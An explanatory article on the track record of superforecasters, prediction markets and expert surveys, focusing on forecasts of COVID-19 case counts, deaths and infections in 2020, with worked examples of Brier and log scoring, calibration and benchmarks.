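# How well forecasters and prediction markets anticipated COVID-19, the invasion of Ukraine and other surprises

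## Who forecasts, and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing evidence, when no formula or long run of data can determine it. Over the past fifteen years, thousands of people have made public forecasts about wars, elections, epidemics and prices, and anyone can check those forecasts against what happened.

Forecasters' track records now matter to a debate about artificial intelligence. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something close to it, rest on judgment because there are no past cases to count. Some people defend such estimates by pointing to forecasters' records. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, since others can track who keeps getting things right. Critics, including Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) in *AI existential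 risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, answer that the records do not cover events without precedent.

### The tournament of 2011–2015

Much of forecasters' reputation comes from a competition run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five research teams gave daily probabilities on hundreds of world events, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers online under the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four. In the first three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts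 on 344 questions.

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project received $150 or $250 a year for staying to the end and making at least 25 forecasts, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters earned a place on a leaderboard, and each year the project named the top 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year, compared with the roughly 2% expected from luck alone. Some of this persistence may be due to the new teams, because teams in general did better than people working alone.

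The project combined its volunteers' forecasts by giving more weight to people with better records, then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, a step called extremizing. AI Impacts' summary under the same title describes this step as still controversial. By Tetlock's figures, which Kokotajlo quotes, the pooled forecasts beat a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. They also beat a market inside the intelligence agencies by 25 to 30%, although its traders had classified information. "Beat by 60%" seems to mean a 60% lower error score.

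IARPA wanted hard questions for its tournament, and it treated anything with a chance below 10% or above 90% as too easy. The tournament is therefore strong evidence that some people forecast geopolitics better than others over some months, but it provides little evidence about events that informed people gave a 2% or 3% chance, because the organisers tried to leave those out.

### Platforms, markets and surveys

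Tetlock later co-founded Good Judgment Inc, a company that sells forecasts. The company says in *Who are the Superforecasters?* that nearly 200 professional superforecasters discuss clients' questions on a private site, and a proprietary algorithm combines their forecasts every day. Outsiders can therefore score the combined forecasts but can't reproduce them. The company also runs Good Judgment Open, a public site where more than 100,000 users can compare their accuracy with the crowd's. The best may qualify to join the professionals. A report that "Good Judgment" gave an event a 20% chance could refer to either group.

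Metaculus is another forecasting platform, but its users don't stake money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that they compete for places on accuracy leaderboards, medals and cash prizes. The platform's crowd forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Older records also contain a "Metaculus Prediction", which Metaculus weighted by forecasters' past performance and extremized (moved closer to 0% or 100%), so there may be two numbers for the same question on the same day.

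Tournament prizes on the site depend on how far a person beats the other participants, so a forecaster can gain by adding weak competitors. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes the extreme case of a forecaster who opens many puppet accounts and fills them with bad forecasts, which improves her relative score but makes the pool of forecasts worse.

INFER, a third platform, began as Foretell at Georgetown University and had moved to a University of Maryland laboratory by the time Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its crowd forecast started as the plain mean of all individual forecasts, according to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* of August 2022. The policy institute RAND helped rebrand the platform in February 2024 and launched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September, according to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). Active forecasters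 could earn occasional rewards, and people with strong records received a monthly stipend as "Pros". The programme has since closed, leaving a read-only archive with 298 scored questions.

A prediction market combines forecasts through trading instead of averaging. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event is 40% likely values the contract at 40 cents on average, so she should buy it at 30 cents, which pushes the price up. The price can therefore be read as a rough probability. It is least reliable near 0% and 100%, because a trader who thinks a 3-cent contract is worth 1 cent must tie up 97 cents to bet against it, perhaps for months, for an average gain of 2 cents, and many will not bother.

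The markets differ mostly in who may trade and how much.

- The University of Iowa has run the Iowa Electronic Markets since 1988 for teaching and research, with stakes of at most a few hundred dollars.
- Betfair is a British exchange where customers bet against one another and the company takes a commission.
- PredictIt is an American political market; one forecaster who started there describes a deposit limit of $800 in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*.
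- Polymarket's traders pay in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar.
- Kalshi is an exchange under a federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

American law on these markets is still changing. The commission has sued nine states that want to regulate them, according to CBS News' *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?*

Surveys of experts are the remaining source of forecasts. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed specialists in infectious disease modelling in 13 rounds and averaged their answers with equal weights. The public summaries named people who had answered at least twice but kept their individual answers anonymous, so experts were not publicly credited or blamed for their accuracy.

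How a group's forecasts are combined can matter as much as who is in the group. Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 39%. Their mean is 10% and their median is 3%. Extremizing the mean would move it closer to zero. If the event then happens, a platform that uses means looks more accurate than one that uses medians, even though the individual forecasts were the same.

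### Two scores

Write *p* for the probability someone gave to an event and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score for that forecast is

B = (p − o)²

and lower is better. The log score is

L = ln(q)

where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, so *q* is *p* if the event happened and 1 − *p* if it did not. A perfect forecast has a log score of 0, every other forecast has a negative one, and higher is better. For a set of questions one takes the average.

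Suppose three forecasters are asked whether a certain country's government will fall before 1 July. Ana says the chance is 20%, Ben 2% and Cara 0.1%. The top row of the table is for someone who answers 50% to every question.

| Forecast | Brier, if it falls | Brier, if it survives | Log, if it falls | Log, if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Ana, 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
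| Ben, 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| Cara, 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | −0.001 |

If the government survives, all three do well and Cara does best. If it falls, Ben's and Cara's Brier scores differ by only 0.04, even though Ben thought its fall twenty times as likely as Cara did, because a Brier score cannot go above 1. Their log scores differ by 3. If Cara had said 0%, her log score would have been minus infinity, and no number of later successes could have repaired her average. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%. For events that people thought very unlikely, the choice of score can decide how large the gap between two forecasters looks.

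Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best result on average by giving the probability they believe. Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. If the score were the probability given to the correct answer, with higher being better, an honest forecast of 17% would average 0.72 and a dishonest 5% would average 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54.

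Scores in the older literature may be on a different scale. IARPA's tournament used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer and so runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, the result is exactly double the figure in the table. Kokotajlo reports 0.14 for the best individual in the tournament's second year, which would be about 0.07 on the scale used here.

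### Calibration, benchmarks and skill

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives 10% happen about one time in ten and events she gives 70% happen about seven times in ten. The tournament's volunteers were close to calibrated over hundreds of questions. On average, they were 65.4% sure of their favoured answer and right 63.3% of the time. Calibration is worth having, but it is easy to achieve. Moore and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster in a city where it rains on half of all days, who says 50% every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

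Rare events make this worse, because a forecast that only repeats the base rate then looks impressive. Suppose 10 out of 100 countries will have a coup this year. Dora knows that about a tenth of such countries have one, so she gives every country 10% and is calibrated. Her Brier score is 0.81 on the ten coups and 0.01 on the other ninety countries, which averages to 0.09. Emil gives 40% to 20 countries he considers fragile, and 8 of them have coups. He gives the other 80 countries 2.5%, and 2 of them do. Emil is calibrated too, with an average of 0.0675, but his forecasts, unlike Dora's, show which countries are more likely to have a coup.

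Dora's 0.09 looks excellent on its own, but her questions were easy to score well on without knowing anything about any particular country. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds report in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that superforecasters scored 0.086 on ForecastBench, a standing test that compares AI models with human forecasters. Someone who always put 71% on the answer that turned out right would get the same score. The superforecasters answered different questions from Dora's, so the two scores can't be meaningfully compared.

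What one needs is a benchmark, meaning a rival forecast on the same questions. A common measure is the Brier skill score, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* presents as a way to compare one forecaster's score with another's:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ benchmark's Brier score)

Against Dora, Emil's skill is 1 − 0.0675/0.09, or 25%. Dora's skill is zero against her own base rate, but 64% against someone who always says 50% and so scores 0.25. A claim of skill therefore means little unless the reader knows the benchmark. Weak benchmarks are common. Metaculus' Baseline score compares a forecast with an even spread over the possible answers, and McAndrew and Reich's "unskilled forecaster" is a similar benchmark on several of their question types. Metaculus also publishes a Peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question,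 a harder benchmark to beat.

The forecasts being compared also have to come from the same date. In the tournament, the average Brier score was 0.14 over a question's last week and 0.10 on its last day, when much of the uncertainty had gone. A comparison of one person's last-day forecast with another's from a month earlier mostly reflects the difference in timing.

### Surprises and unprecedented events

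A surprise is an event that most informed observers thought unlikely at some stated earlier date. An unprecedented event is one with no closely similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency. An event can be either one without being the other, but people arguing over AI risk estimates tend to conflate the two.

| | Has close precedents | Has no close precedent |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprise** | Donald Trump's election in 2016, seen from the day before | Stay-at-home orders across much of the world in spring 2020, seen from 1 January |
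| **No surprise** | Vladimir Putin's re-election in 2024, seen from a month before | Britain's exit from the European Union on 31 January 2020, seen from a week before |

A good record of forecasting surprises may not include any unprecedented events, because surprises can have precedents. Underdogs, for example, had won elections many times before 2016. An unprecedented event may also be easy to forecast. No member state had ever left the European Union before Britain did, yet by the last week of January 2020 hardly anyone doubted that it would.

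Narayanan and Kapoor grant that being unprecedented is also a matter of degree. They quote Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had done so, but a forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Each of these is a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how often such events happen, and each would give a different starting estimate. There is no rule for choosing among them, and it is unclear how loosely a class can fit the case before the estimate becomes meaningless.

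### The steps of the judgment

To find out whether someone showed skill on a surprising event, one has to settle several things, roughly in this order:

1. When did they make the forecast, and what did people know by then? Early forecasts of COVID-19 turn on this.
2. Who else was forecasting the same thing? For COVID-19 there were experts, crowds and computer models.
3. Did the rival forecasts answer the same question? Those on Russia's invasion of Ukraine often did not.
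4. Did they get the timing right as well as the event? Kabul, Kyiv and Damascus are the test cases.
5. If the forecast was of a quantity, such as inflation in 2021 and 2022, how wide was the range?
6. How much can a single outcome show? The Brexit referendum was one vote.
7. Were the outcomes really separate? In the 2016 US election the forecasts for many states failed together.
8. Does an advantage hold up over many contests? Election markets and polls have met repeatedly since 1988.
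9. What about the false alarms, and the events on which nobody thought to ask a question?

Readers can apply the same checks to forecasts of AI progress since 2022 and to the claims each side in the AI dispute makes about forecasters' records.

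## Early forecasts of COVID-19: why the date of a forecast matters

On 28 January 2020, Good Judgment asked on its public site how many cases of the new coronavirus the World Health Organization (WHO) would have reported by 20 March. The WHO's total the day before was 2,798. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) offered five answers: less than 10,000, 10,000 to 25,000, 25,000 to 100,000, 100,000 to 200,000, and more than 200,000, which turned out to be right.

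On the public site, 831 people forecast on this question, over four times the usual number. Good Judgment's professional superforecasters answered it separately, as a panel. The forecasts can look very good or very bad, depending on which group is scored and on which day.

### Seven weeks of one question

Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, reported that in early February the superforecasters expected between 100,000 and 200,000 cases. This was a good forecast for its date. Johns Hopkins University, which kept a widely used tally, counted about 17,500 cases on 3 February, so the panel foresaw at least a fivefold rise in under seven weeks.

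By 20 February the total number of cases was above 74,000, nearly all of them in China, where growth had slowed. The superforecasters now gave "more than 200,000" a 3% chance, according to *New blog* by the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies risk communication. Two weeks later they still saw no reason to change that forecast. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Superforecasting with Robert de Neufville* (2020), de Neufville, one of the superforecasters, described the panel's pooled forecast as roughly a median, slightly extremized (moved closer to 0% or 100%), so some members may well have put the chance above 3%.

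The number was understandably low, because the count would have to rise by another 125,000 in a month and the Chinese outbreak was subsiding. But the virus was by then spreading in South Korea, Iran and Italy. On 2 March Johns Hopkins counted 89,197 cases worldwide, including 9,171 outside China. Metaculus had asked its users to forecast both numbers and stopped taking forecasts the day before. The crowd's last median for the world total, in a question by the user Tamay (2020), was 94,100, which was too high. The count outside China was the one that mattered for the rest of March, and the crowd's last median for it was too low, at 7,847 (Metaculus, *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China*, 2020).

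In early March, the superforecasters' confidence that the WHO would count 100,000 to 200,000 cases by 20 March peaked at 96%. *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a weekly note from the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, put it at 86% on 13 March, two days after the WHO declared a pandemic, and the chance of more than 200,000 had risen to 13%. The WHO's count was then 125,288. According to the note's commentary, the count would reach about 190,000 by 20 March at the current daily increase, but faster growth could take it past 200,000.

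That calculation assumes a fixed number of new cases a day, which is a poor model of an epidemic. China accounted for about 80,000 of the cases on 2 March and added few afterwards, so cases elsewhere must have grown from about 9,000 to about 45,000 in ten days, or 17% a day. Seven more days at that rate gives 138,000, and adding China's 80,000 gives 218,000 by 19 March. Anyone could have done this calculation on 13 March. Governments were starting to close schools and borders, so it was less clear then than in hindsight that the growth would continue, but 13% still looks low. De Neufville said in April that people had badly underpredicted cases even a week or two ahead because they are terrible at thinking about exponential growth, and that this was true "to some extent" of the superforecasters too.

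The WHO's count passed 200,000 on 19 March. If the deadline had been 18 March, the panel's favourite range would have been correct. This makes the failure a little less serious, but when a count can double in about a week, forecasters should expect to be wrong about the day it passes a threshold. Putting 96% on one range barely allowed for that error.

Much less is on record about the public crowd on Good Judgment Open. Its closing forecast was 100% on the right answer, but the site accepted forecasts until the early morning of 20 March, by which time the WHO had already published a count above 200,000. The leaderboard offers limited evidence about the earlier weeks. Good Judgment Open rates people by how far their average Brier score falls below the median participant's, and the best person on this question came out 0.389 below. The lowest possible score is 0, for a perfect forecast, so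 the median participant must have averaged at least 0.389 over the days that person was forecasting, on the older scale that runs from 0 to 2.

### Scoring the 3%

The table scores each forecast of "more than 200,000" as a yes-or-no question. The top row is for someone who gives each of the five ranges a 20% chance.

| Forecast | Latest count | Chance given | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | – | 20% | 0.640 | −1.61 |
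| Superforecasters, 20 February | over 74,000 | 3% | 0.941 | −3.51 |
| Superforecasters, early March | about 89,000 | 3% | 0.941 | −3.51 |
| Superforecasters, 13 March | 125,288 | 13% | 0.757 | −2.04 |
| Public crowd, at the close | over 200,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The superforecasters did worse than the even spread on every date in the table, including the one a week before the deadline. The even spread is also a very weak benchmark. A running total can't fall, so the two lowest ranges were already impossible by 20 February, but an even spread still put 40% of its probability on them. Someone who knew only the current count and divided the probability evenly among the three remaining ranges would have given the right answer 33% and scored 0.444.

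The panel does better under a score that gives credit for near misses, which is reasonable here given how near the miss was. The ordinary Brier score ignores the order of the five ranges, so a forecaster who puts everything on 100,000 to 200,000 scores the same as one who puts everything on less than 10,000, despite having come closer. An alternative is to score the forecast at each of the four boundaries between the ranges, on whether the count ended above it, and average the four Brier scores. The panel's early March forecast then scores 0.235, which beats the 0.300 for an even spread over all five ranges. It again loses to an even spread over the three ranges still possible, a fair benchmark, which scores 0.139.

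### At the close, on a fixed day, or on average

Suppose Fay says 3% for the first 45 days of this question, 13% for the next six, and 100% on the last day, when the WHO's figure is out. Gus says 30% on the first day and never changes it.

| When scored | Fay's Brier | Gus's Brier |
|---|---|---|
| At the close | 0 | 0.49 |
| On 20 February | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Average over 52 days | 0.90 | 0.49 |

Fay wins easily if only the closing forecast counts, but she loses badly on the other two. Her forecasts roughly follow the superforecasters' known numbers and then end at the public crowd's final 100%. It is therefore a mistake to quote that 100% as evidence that forecasters saw the pandemic coming.

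Scoring the last forecast before a question closes is still worthwhile if the question closes long before the outcome, but if it closes as the answer comes out, the score mostly shows whether forecasters were reading the news.

Judging forecasts as they stood on a fixed day suits a decision with a deadline. A hospital that had to order protective equipment by 20 February needed that day's forecast and could not use one from mid-March. A fixed day also puts rival forecasters on an equal footing. The danger is that somebody picks the day afterwards. Law and the Winton Centre wrote about the same panel and the same question, but Law counted the panel's early February range among its successes, while the Winton Centre took the 3% it gave on 20 February as a lesson in humility. Metaculus avoids this problem by setting a "spot scoring time" for each question, though on its first question about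 coronavirus infections this was 20 January, one day after the question opened, when probably few of its eventual forecasters had arrived.

Averaging scores over the life of a question suits a contest in which people are supposed to keep updating, because it rewards those who are accurate early and gives little credit for a last-minute correction. But the average depends on when the question opened, so averages from different questions may cover quite different stages of an epidemic. The average can also show that a forecast improved late. The Metaculus crowd's final forecast of cases outside China was only 14% below the true count, but its average Baseline score was −13.9, worse than an even spread over the possible answers.

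A fixed early date is the best of these for judging whether someone anticipated a surprise, as long as one also reports the forecasts made before and after it.

### Reported cases and estimated infections

Metaculus opened a question on 19 January, nine days before Good Judgment Open did. *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020) was about the number that experts would estimate to have occurred before 2021. The 74 participants' last collective forecast, from 10 February, gave a 78.9% probability to the highest available answer, more than 100,000, which was correct. People sometimes mistakenly date that forecast to the day the question opened, which would make it remarkable.

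It is also a forecast about a different quantity. A reported case is one that a laboratory or a doctor has confirmed and a government has passed on. The number of reported cases depends on how much testing there is and on the rules for counting. In mid-February, for example, the WHO began to include patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test, and Good Judgment Open had to add a note saying that these would count. Estimated infections include everyone who caught the virus, tested or not, and researchers infer the number from blood surveys, deaths or models.

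Actual infections can far exceed reported cases. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten estimated the gap for India, which had reported 10.3 million cases by the end of 2020. A survey around that date found signs of past infection in 21.4% of adults. If children had caught the virus at the same rate, about 292 million Indians had been infected, 28 times the reported number.

"More than 100,000 infections in 2020" was a much easier threshold to reach than "more than 200,000 reported cases by 20 March". By the end of January, modellers in Hong Kong had estimated that about 76,000 people in Wuhan alone were already infected. On 10 February, with almost eleven months of the year left, the crowd still gave a 21% chance to a total under 100,000. Given the Hong Kong estimate, that looks too high, if anything.

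The people who wrote the questions were also surprised. Metaculus set 100,000 as the top answer to one question, then opened a second version eight days later with a range up to one billion. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus* (2020) opened on 21 February. Its highest range was "more than 5,500" deaths by 1 June, and the WHO's count passed 5,500 on 15 March.

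The second version, Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred before 2021?* (2020), drew 330 forecasters and closed on 28 March. The crowd's final median was 331 million, with a quarter of the probability below 64 million and 28.8% above one billion. In January 2022 Metaculus resolved the question as more than one billion. The median was therefore at least three times too low, although putting 28.8% on the correct outcome was respectable with nine months of the year left. If the question had been about reported cases, the answer would have been roughly 83 million, and the same median would have been four times too high.

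That 28.8% dates from late March, when much of Europe was in lockdown. One can partly recover the crowd's February forecast from its score. For a range with an open top, Metaculus' Baseline score is 50 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the crowd's probability to 5%, averaged over time. The crowd's score of 30.1 on this question corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% for more than a billion infections. Since the crowd finished at 28.8%, it must have been below 9% for a good part of February. By the same calculation, its score of 91.4 on the first question corresponds to about 31% for more than 100,000, compared with 78.9% at the close.

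### Share prices, a pandemic bond and a few bets

In April 2020, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, on Slate Star Codex, that hardly anybody saw the pandemic coming. As evidence, he cited the stock market, which reached a record high on 12 February and "didn't really start plummeting until mid-March".

Alexander is right that investors were calm in mid-February, but they stopped being calm about two weeks earlier than he says. The Dow Jones index of 30 companies peaked on 12 February, according to The Nation Thailand's *U.S. markets wrap up worst week since the 2008 financial crisis* (2020). The broader S&P 500 did not reach its record close until 19 February, and then lost 10% in six trading days, according to S&P Global, which publishes the index. It fell 11% in the week to 28 February, its worst week since the financial crisis, and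 Fortune (2020) put the loss in American share values at almost $3 trillion. The index collapsed again in March, falling 9.5% on 12 March alone.

A fall in share prices is hard to turn into a probability. An 11% drop could mean that investors were certain of losing 11%, or that they saw a one-in-three chance of losing a third. The timing of the fall is more informative. At the beginning of March, after the worst week for shares in over a decade, the superforecasters still gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases.

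An earlier issue of Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) shows that the panel's probability that the euro area would avoid a quarter of contraction through the end of 2020 fell from 78% in early February to 51% on 6 March. Its probability of an American recession doubled from 18% in January to 36% in March, according to Good Judgment. Both economies shrank that spring. The panel seems to have revised its forecasts of economic damage but not of case numbers, which is odd, because both depended on how far the virus would spread.

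A World Bank bond, sold in 2017 to raise money for poor countries in a pandemic, was a more direct bet on the outbreak. Buyers of the riskier class, worth $95 million, earned more than 11% a year above the standard interest rate in return for the risk of losing their money in a bad enough epidemic. The Business Standard's *World Bank pandemic bond under pressure as coronavirus spreads* reported that a total loss required more than 2,500 deaths across more than eight countries. The virus had killed about 2,000 people when the article appeared, so investors were mainly betting on whether it would spread to more countries.

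By mid-February the riskier notes were trading at around 60 cents on the dollar, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Pandemic bond marked down on coronavirus fears*. If we ignore interest and assume that holders would lose either everything or nothing, that price implies a 40% chance of losing everything. The figure is rough because the notes weren't traded on an exchange, and around 19 February one broker quoted 45 cents and another 62.5. Sources also disagree about how far the notes had fallen during an earlier Ebola outbreak, with The Business Standard giving a little over 70 cents and Claims Journal (2020) giving 40. Buyers also want a discount on notes that are so hard to resell, which makes the implied chance too high, but these problems are unlikely to bring it down to anything near 3%. The bond's conditions and deadline differed from those of the 200,000-case question, so the two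 probabilities can't be compared directly, but some investors clearly took worldwide spread seriously in mid-February. Holders of the riskier class lost all their capital that April.

Prediction markets provided few early forecasts of COVID-19. American law treats most betting on events as gambling, and PredictIt could run only a limited number of markets, as Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday* explained. PredictIt's traders did bet on the economic effects. In mid-February they thought it at least 90% likely that China's first-quarter growth would be 5.7% or lower, according to Luckbox's *Trading China's Coronavirus (Part 7)*, and a Reuters poll of 40 economists forecast a drop to 4.5%. The Chinese economy then shrank by 6.8%, so the traders were right, but the threshold they bet on was far above the outcome. The odds of an American recession on PredictIt also rose sharply in the days before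 24 February, as Econbrowser's *Recession Probability for Term Spread thru 2/24* noted at the time. By April 2020 some people were betting illegally on the number of COVID-19 deaths, according to Mother Jones' *Polymarket's Hot New Bet* (2026), but that was too late to count as an early forecast.

### Would 10% have been enough?

Alexander accepted that the scale of the pandemic was very hard to predict in mid-February, and cited the superforecasters' 3% as evidence. His main criticism was that journalists and officials waited for proof before acting. In his view, they heard that a disaster was unlikely and assumed it would not happen, without asking how unlikely it was. He argued that a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills hundreds of thousands of people and wrecks the world economy should have been the headline, and would have justified quarantines and social distancing straight away.

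The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*, it is worth taking when *p* is greater than *C/L*. Where the loss is twenty times the cost, the threshold is 5%, so a government should act on a forecast of 10% but not on one of 3%. The forecast therefore matters more than Alexander's title suggests, because a government that trusted the lower figure could have weighed the costs correctly and still done nothing. Both forecasts justify a precaution only if it costs less than about a thirtieth of the loss, as stockpiling masks does.

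Alexander also praised people who raised the alarm without claiming to know what would happen, such as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare in February 2020. In 2014 she gave a similar warning about Ebola, citing an official projection of up to a million cases. There were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because she said only that it might be bad. That is fair for one warning, but if someone never gives a number, nobody can show over many outbreaks that they warned too often. Alexander himself wanted journalists to ask experts for numerical probabilities.

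It's unclear whether the superforecasters gave a disastrous pandemic even a 10% chance. Their 3%, which people often quote as the answer, was only the chance that one case count would pass one threshold by 20 March. A pandemic that fell short of that threshold, with 150,000 cases by then and many millions by summer, would have been just as disastrous. Their forecast for the euro area gives an upper limit. In early February they put the chance of any contraction there by the end of 2020, from whatever cause, at only about 22%, so they can't consistently have given a higher chance to a pandemic that devastated the world economy.

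The Metaculus crowd probably did give Alexander's disaster that high a chance. It typically put the chance of more than a billion infections at about 9%, and lower in February, but Alexander's disaster was far smaller. If the virus killed 1% of the people it infected, 30 million infections would mean 300,000 deaths, and the crowd must have thought 30 million infections much more likely than a billion.

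## COVID-19 experts, crowds and models compared

Although the even spread beat the superforecasters' 3%, no one would have followed it as advice. In spring 2020 a health official could have turned to epidemiologists, a crowd on a forecasting platform, a computer model or her own common sense. A fair benchmark is the best forecast available to her at the time, so a forecast could miss by half and still be the best one to use.

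### Thirteen surveys of American modellers

McAndrew and Reich began their surveys on 18 February 2020, before any large modelling project had published forecasts for the United States. They invited 72 experts, of whom 41 took part, and between 15 and 22 answered each week. At the start of each week until 11 May, the experts forecast how many confirmed cases the country would have reported by Sunday.

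In the first four surveys, the median of the pooled forecast was on average 51% below the true count. Over the other nine, the average error was only 2.5%, but this understates the typical miss because forecasts that were too high cancel out those that were too low. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) point out in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* that in the fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, the pool's 80% range for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180 cases. The count was 33,404, so the median must have been at least 28% too low that week. A week later the count was 139,061, having grown by about 23% a day. At that rate, a forecast of half the true count is only about three and a half days behind.

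Despite these medians, all thirteen of the pool's 90% ranges contained the true count. This is possible because McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities. Suppose nine experts spread their forecasts evenly between 900 and 1,100 cases, and a tenth between 2,000 and 4,000. The pooled median is about 1,010, but the pool still gives a 10% chance to the tenth expert's range, so its 90% range runs from about 910 to 3,000. If the count turns out to be 2,500, it falls within the pool's range even though the median is 60% too low and nine of the ten experts gave that count no chance. The pooled range reflects how much the experts disagreed, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that all ten make.

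McAndrew and Reich took the thirteen hits as a sign that the ranges were perhaps too wide. This is weak evidence, because if the weeks were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get all thirteen about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³).

Individual experts did worse than the pool, which ranked in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. On weekly cases, the median expert scored worse in each of the first five surveys than the study's "unskilled forecaster", which spread its probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers anyone on the panel had named. Nobody could have used this benchmark instead of the experts, because it was built from their answers. Those five surveys asked for a smallest, most likely and largest number, and the scoring gave no probability to anything outside that range, so an expert whose largest number was too low got the worst possible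 score. No expert was consistently the best, and giving more weight to experts with better records did not improve the pool much.

Of the 18 experts who forecast the count for 29 March, only 3 gave an 80% range that included the actual figure. The forum post *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts* at first argued that about 14 of the ranges should have included it, then withdrew the argument after a reader objected. If 18 sensible people each give a central 80% range for one roll of a hundred-sided die, they will all say 10 to 90, and the roll will fall inside everybody's range or nobody's. The experts' 15 misses likewise all concerned one number, so they are much weaker evidence of overconfidence than 15 separate failures would be. Some of the ranges were still so narrow that missing counts heavily against the experts who gave them.

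The panel also forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020. In five surveys between 16 March and 4 May, its median ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, well below the reported total of 336,802. These forecasts were still closer than that of a computer model used by the federal government, which in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. On 16 March, when the virus had killed fewer than 100 Americans, the panel gave a 45% chance to more than 250,000 deaths.

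Agreement between rival forecasts can be misleading too. The panel's estimates of how many Americans had already caught the virus matched those of models at the time, but for early March both were 100 to 1,000 times lower than most estimates researchers made a year later.

### British experts and the public

Recchia and colleagues compared experts with laypeople, mostly between 7 and 12 April 2020. They recruited 140 British experts through social media, including 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, some of whom held more than one role. The 2,086 laypeople came from two survey companies. Everyone answered four questions and gave a range for each answer that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. The table shows each group's median answers, with a separate column for laypeople in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

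| Question, for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Average number of ranges that held the outcome | – | 1.8 of 4 | 0.7 of 4 | 0.5 of 4 |

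The experts were overconfident. Their ranges held the outcome on fewer than three of the four questions, the number expected of a calibrated person, and their median for deaths was 60% too low. They still did better than both groups of laypeople on every question. In Germany, a survey in mid-March asked the public how many people there would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year, and deaths passed the median answer 16 days later.

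The experts' lead is smallest on deaths, the only one of the four outcomes that was counted rather than estimated. The other three depend on fatality rates that Imperial College London estimated in October 2020, with infections calculated by dividing deaths by one of those rates. Experts had probably seen early estimates of the fatality rate, which would have helped them on all three of those questions.

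The British experts' 1.8 out of 4 is an average over individuals, whereas the American panel's 13 out of 13 describes its pooled forecasts, so comparing the two doesn't show that the Americans were better calibrated.

### Experts against a practised crowd

Starting with the American expert panel's tenth survey, in late April 2020, Metaculus asked its own users the same questions. It then compared the two groups on the first eight questions to resolve clearly. On the four with fixed answer ranges, the crowd's average Brier score was 0.30 and the experts' was 0.66, on the older scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. On the four that asked for a number, the crowd's median was off by 11.2% on average and the experts' by 25.8%. Metaculus left out a ninth question because users had disagreed about which day's count it meant. The crowd did worse than the experts on that question, but with it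 included, the crowd's average Brier score would still be better, at 0.46 compared with 0.68.

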